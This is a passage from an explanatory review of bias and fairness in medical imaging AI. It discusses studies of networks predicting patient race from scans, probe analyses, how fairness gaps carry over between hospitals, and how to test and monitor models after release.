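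Akgül and colleagues suggest that poor lighting or contrast may hide the eyes more often in some groups' pictures, in which case giving those pictures more weight teaches the model to fit noise. Their significance tests treat video frames as independent, although many frames show the same person, so small changes in the tables may be due to chance.

### Recognising race from medical scans

In hospitals, a correction may also have to deal with group information that nobody can see in the image. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans. Radiologists generally believe that people can't do this, though the study did not formally test any radiologists.

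For Black patients, the networks' AUC on chest X-rays was 0.94 to 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It was still 0.96 to 0.98 on X-rays from collections the networks had not trained on. The AUC was 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT and 0.81 on mammograms.

Gichoya and colleagues then looked for what allowed the networks to predict race from X-rays. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Hiding the brightest parts of the X-ray, such as bone, made little difference to the networks' predictions. The networks could usually predict race from one ninth of the image. They also did well on filtered images that the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays.

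These tests rule out simple explanations based on what the hospitals recorded, but they don't rule out every indirect one. The paper also includes a result that fits less well, which is that the AUC dropped to 0.75 when the training data had an equal mix of diseases. The drop might be due to a smaller training set or to a link between race and disease.

For heart ultrasound, by contrast, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that networks predicted age and sex well across institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well. The experiments suggest that the networks inferred race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

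### Does the diagnosis use the patient's race?

Gichoya and colleagues also write that AI models appear to use this ability to produce different outcomes for different racial groups, but their experiments did not test that. A network can hold information about race without using it in a diagnosis.

Suppose an embedding has two numbers. Ill patients have (3, 1) if they belong to group A and (1, 3) if they belong to group B, while healthy patients have (−1, −3) in group A and (−3, −1) in group B. Adding the numbers gives 4 for everyone who is ill and −4 for everyone who is healthy. Subtracting the second from the first gives 2 for group A and −2 for group B. A probe would identify the group perfectly, although the diagnosis does not depend on group.

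In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021), Glocker, Jones and colleagues showed that this problem affects real networks. They trained probes to predict race from the features that four networks extracted from Stanford chest X-rays.

| Source of the features | AUC, white | AUC, Asian | AUC, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease network, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
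| Disease network, white patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet network | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The ImageNet network had not been trained on X-rays, yet a probe could predict race from its features as accurately as from those of the disease networks. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that a network learned about race in order to diagnose disease. When Glocker and colleagues trained a network to predict race and disease together, its AUC for race was about 0.17 higher on average than the probe's. The ordinary disease network had evidently kept much less racial information than it could have.

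Glocker and colleagues also checked whether the test data could explain the gaps. They used one cut-off for all patients, set so that the overall false positive rate for "no finding" was 20%. A false positive here is an ill patient whom the network classified as healthy. The rate for Black patients was about 23% in the Stanford data and 25% in the Boston data. They then resampled the test images so that racial groups were equally common and similar in age and disease rates, and the false positive rates moved close to 20% in every group.

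But the network still detected fluid around the lungs less well in Black patients from Stanford, so the mix of patients cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers found no strong evidence that the network used race to make its diagnoses, though some statistical tests suggested an association. Resampling also cannot correct labels that are wrong because doctors missed disease.

### From one hospital to others

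In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on the Boston X-rays, one for each combination of four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients, six training methods, 12 settings and three random starts. They measured how well a probe could identify a patient's group, and how much the rate of missed disease differed between groups.

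Networks whose features contained more information about the group tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age on the "no finding" task, 0.71 for race on detecting fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex on detecting a collapsed lung. These correlations support the idea that networks use group membership as a shortcut, but a third factor, such as training time, could affect both measurements.

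Corrections worked well on new patients from the original hospital. With ordinary training, the miss rate for enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Group DRO and adversarial training produced networks that closed this gap and had a similar AUC. This need not contradict *MEDFAIR*, which mainly used AUC. AUC does not depend on a cut-off, and groups with the same AUC can have different miss rates at a given cut-off. The five alternative methods together also produced 180 networks for each task and grouping, compared with 36 for ordinary training, so they had more chances to produce an unusually fair one by luck.

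For "no finding", networks with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration, with correlations from −0.45 to −0.85. The fairer networks also had lower average precision.

The same pattern appeared in other kinds of images. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that an eye disease network's miss rates differed by 43 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 60 to 80, but by only 3 points between the sexes. On skin images, the gaps were under 2 points.

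Yang and colleagues then tested the Boston networks on X-rays from Stanford, the NIH, Spain and Vietnam. Networks that were accurate in Boston were generally accurate elsewhere, but their fairness was much less predictable. Across 16 combinations of task and patient grouping, the correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was negative in five and below 0.5 in another three. It ranged from 0.98 for detecting fluid with patients grouped by age to −0.50 for detecting collapsed lungs with patients grouped by both sex and race.

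To see where a new gap comes from, let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be two groups' error rates at the original hospital, and $e'_1$ and $e'_2$ their rates at the new one:

$$e'_1-e'_2=(e_1-e_2)+(e'_1-e_1)-(e'_2-e_2)$$

One network trained at Stanford classified ill patients as healthy at nearly the same rate for women and men there, with a gap of only 0.1 percentage points. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which widened the gap to 3.2 points. Nearly all of that gap came from the move to Boston, so further correction on Stanford data would have had only a 0.1-point gap to reduce.

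### Whether to remove group information

The best argument for removing group information comes from Yang and colleagues, who tried to predict which networks would be fairest on data from outside Boston. They considered only networks with nearly the best AUC in Boston, and compared eight rules for choosing among them across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and grouping. Choosing the network whose features revealed least about the group led to smaller gaps on outside data than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Of the training methods, adversarial training did best. This makes sense if the link between group and disease differs between hospitals, because a network that relies on that link will make new mistakes at a new hospital.

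The evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of about $10^{-93}$ suggests. A rank test on two sets of 42 results cannot give a p-value below about $10^{-24}$, so the calculation presumably counted resamples as independent results, as in the CheXzero study. The comparison also uses the gap between groups, which can shrink because the better-performing group gets worse (levelling down).

Gichoya and colleagues doubt that racial information can be removed, because it survives cropping, blurring and added noise. Their results show that editing the images is unlikely to work, but they didn't test removing the information from the features during training, which Yang and colleagues achieved at least partly. Glocker and colleagues call research on removing such information encouraging, but cite work showing that a fair model may sometimes need it. Their probe results also suggest caution, because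 removing information that a diagnosis doesn't use has no obvious benefit and could damage useful features.

Demographic information is sometimes medically relevant. Sex affects the risk of breast cancer, for example. Yang and colleagues agree that a network should rely on such information as much as its real effect justifies. Race is a harder case because its link to disease may depend on poverty or access to care, which vary from place to place.

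Removing group information is worth trying when a product will move between hospitals, but developers should not judge success by how well the network hides the group. If two networks have similar error rates in every group, a developer could reasonably prefer the one that reveals less about group membership. A network that reveals less but misses more cases in some group is hard to justify.

### Testing elsewhere and after release

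Testing a model on outside data can reveal problems even when the model has no known bias. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025), a systematic review, reports that specificity, the share of healthy people whom a model correctly clears, fell by up to 24% when researchers tested models on outside data. Most models still found over 85% of cases. A hospital that checked only for missed disease would not have noticed the extra false alarms.

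The developer should test the correction on outside data that differs from the development data in ways expected in use, such as other scanners and a different mix of patients. The test should use the same cut-off that users will have. If the hospital plans to adjust the cut-off locally, the test should include that adjustment. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require outside validation of medical AI and relied on the developer's own assessment. A hospital may therefore have to run this test itself.

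Measurement has to continue because patients, scanners and software change, and it may take longer than many buyers expect. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between miss rates of 10% and 15% requires about 690 patients with the disease in each group. If 5% of scans show the disease, that means nearly 14,000 scans per group, which would take more than two and a half years at 100 scans per group a week, so small hospitals will need to pool their results.

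The hospital also has to find the missed cases. A second doctor can read a random sample of the scans that the model cleared, or staff can check later records for a diagnosis. In the meantime, the hospital can track how often the model flags scans from each group. A sudden change in that rate is a reason to check sooner, though it does not prove that errors have increased. A new scanner or a new version of the model is also a reason to check sooner.
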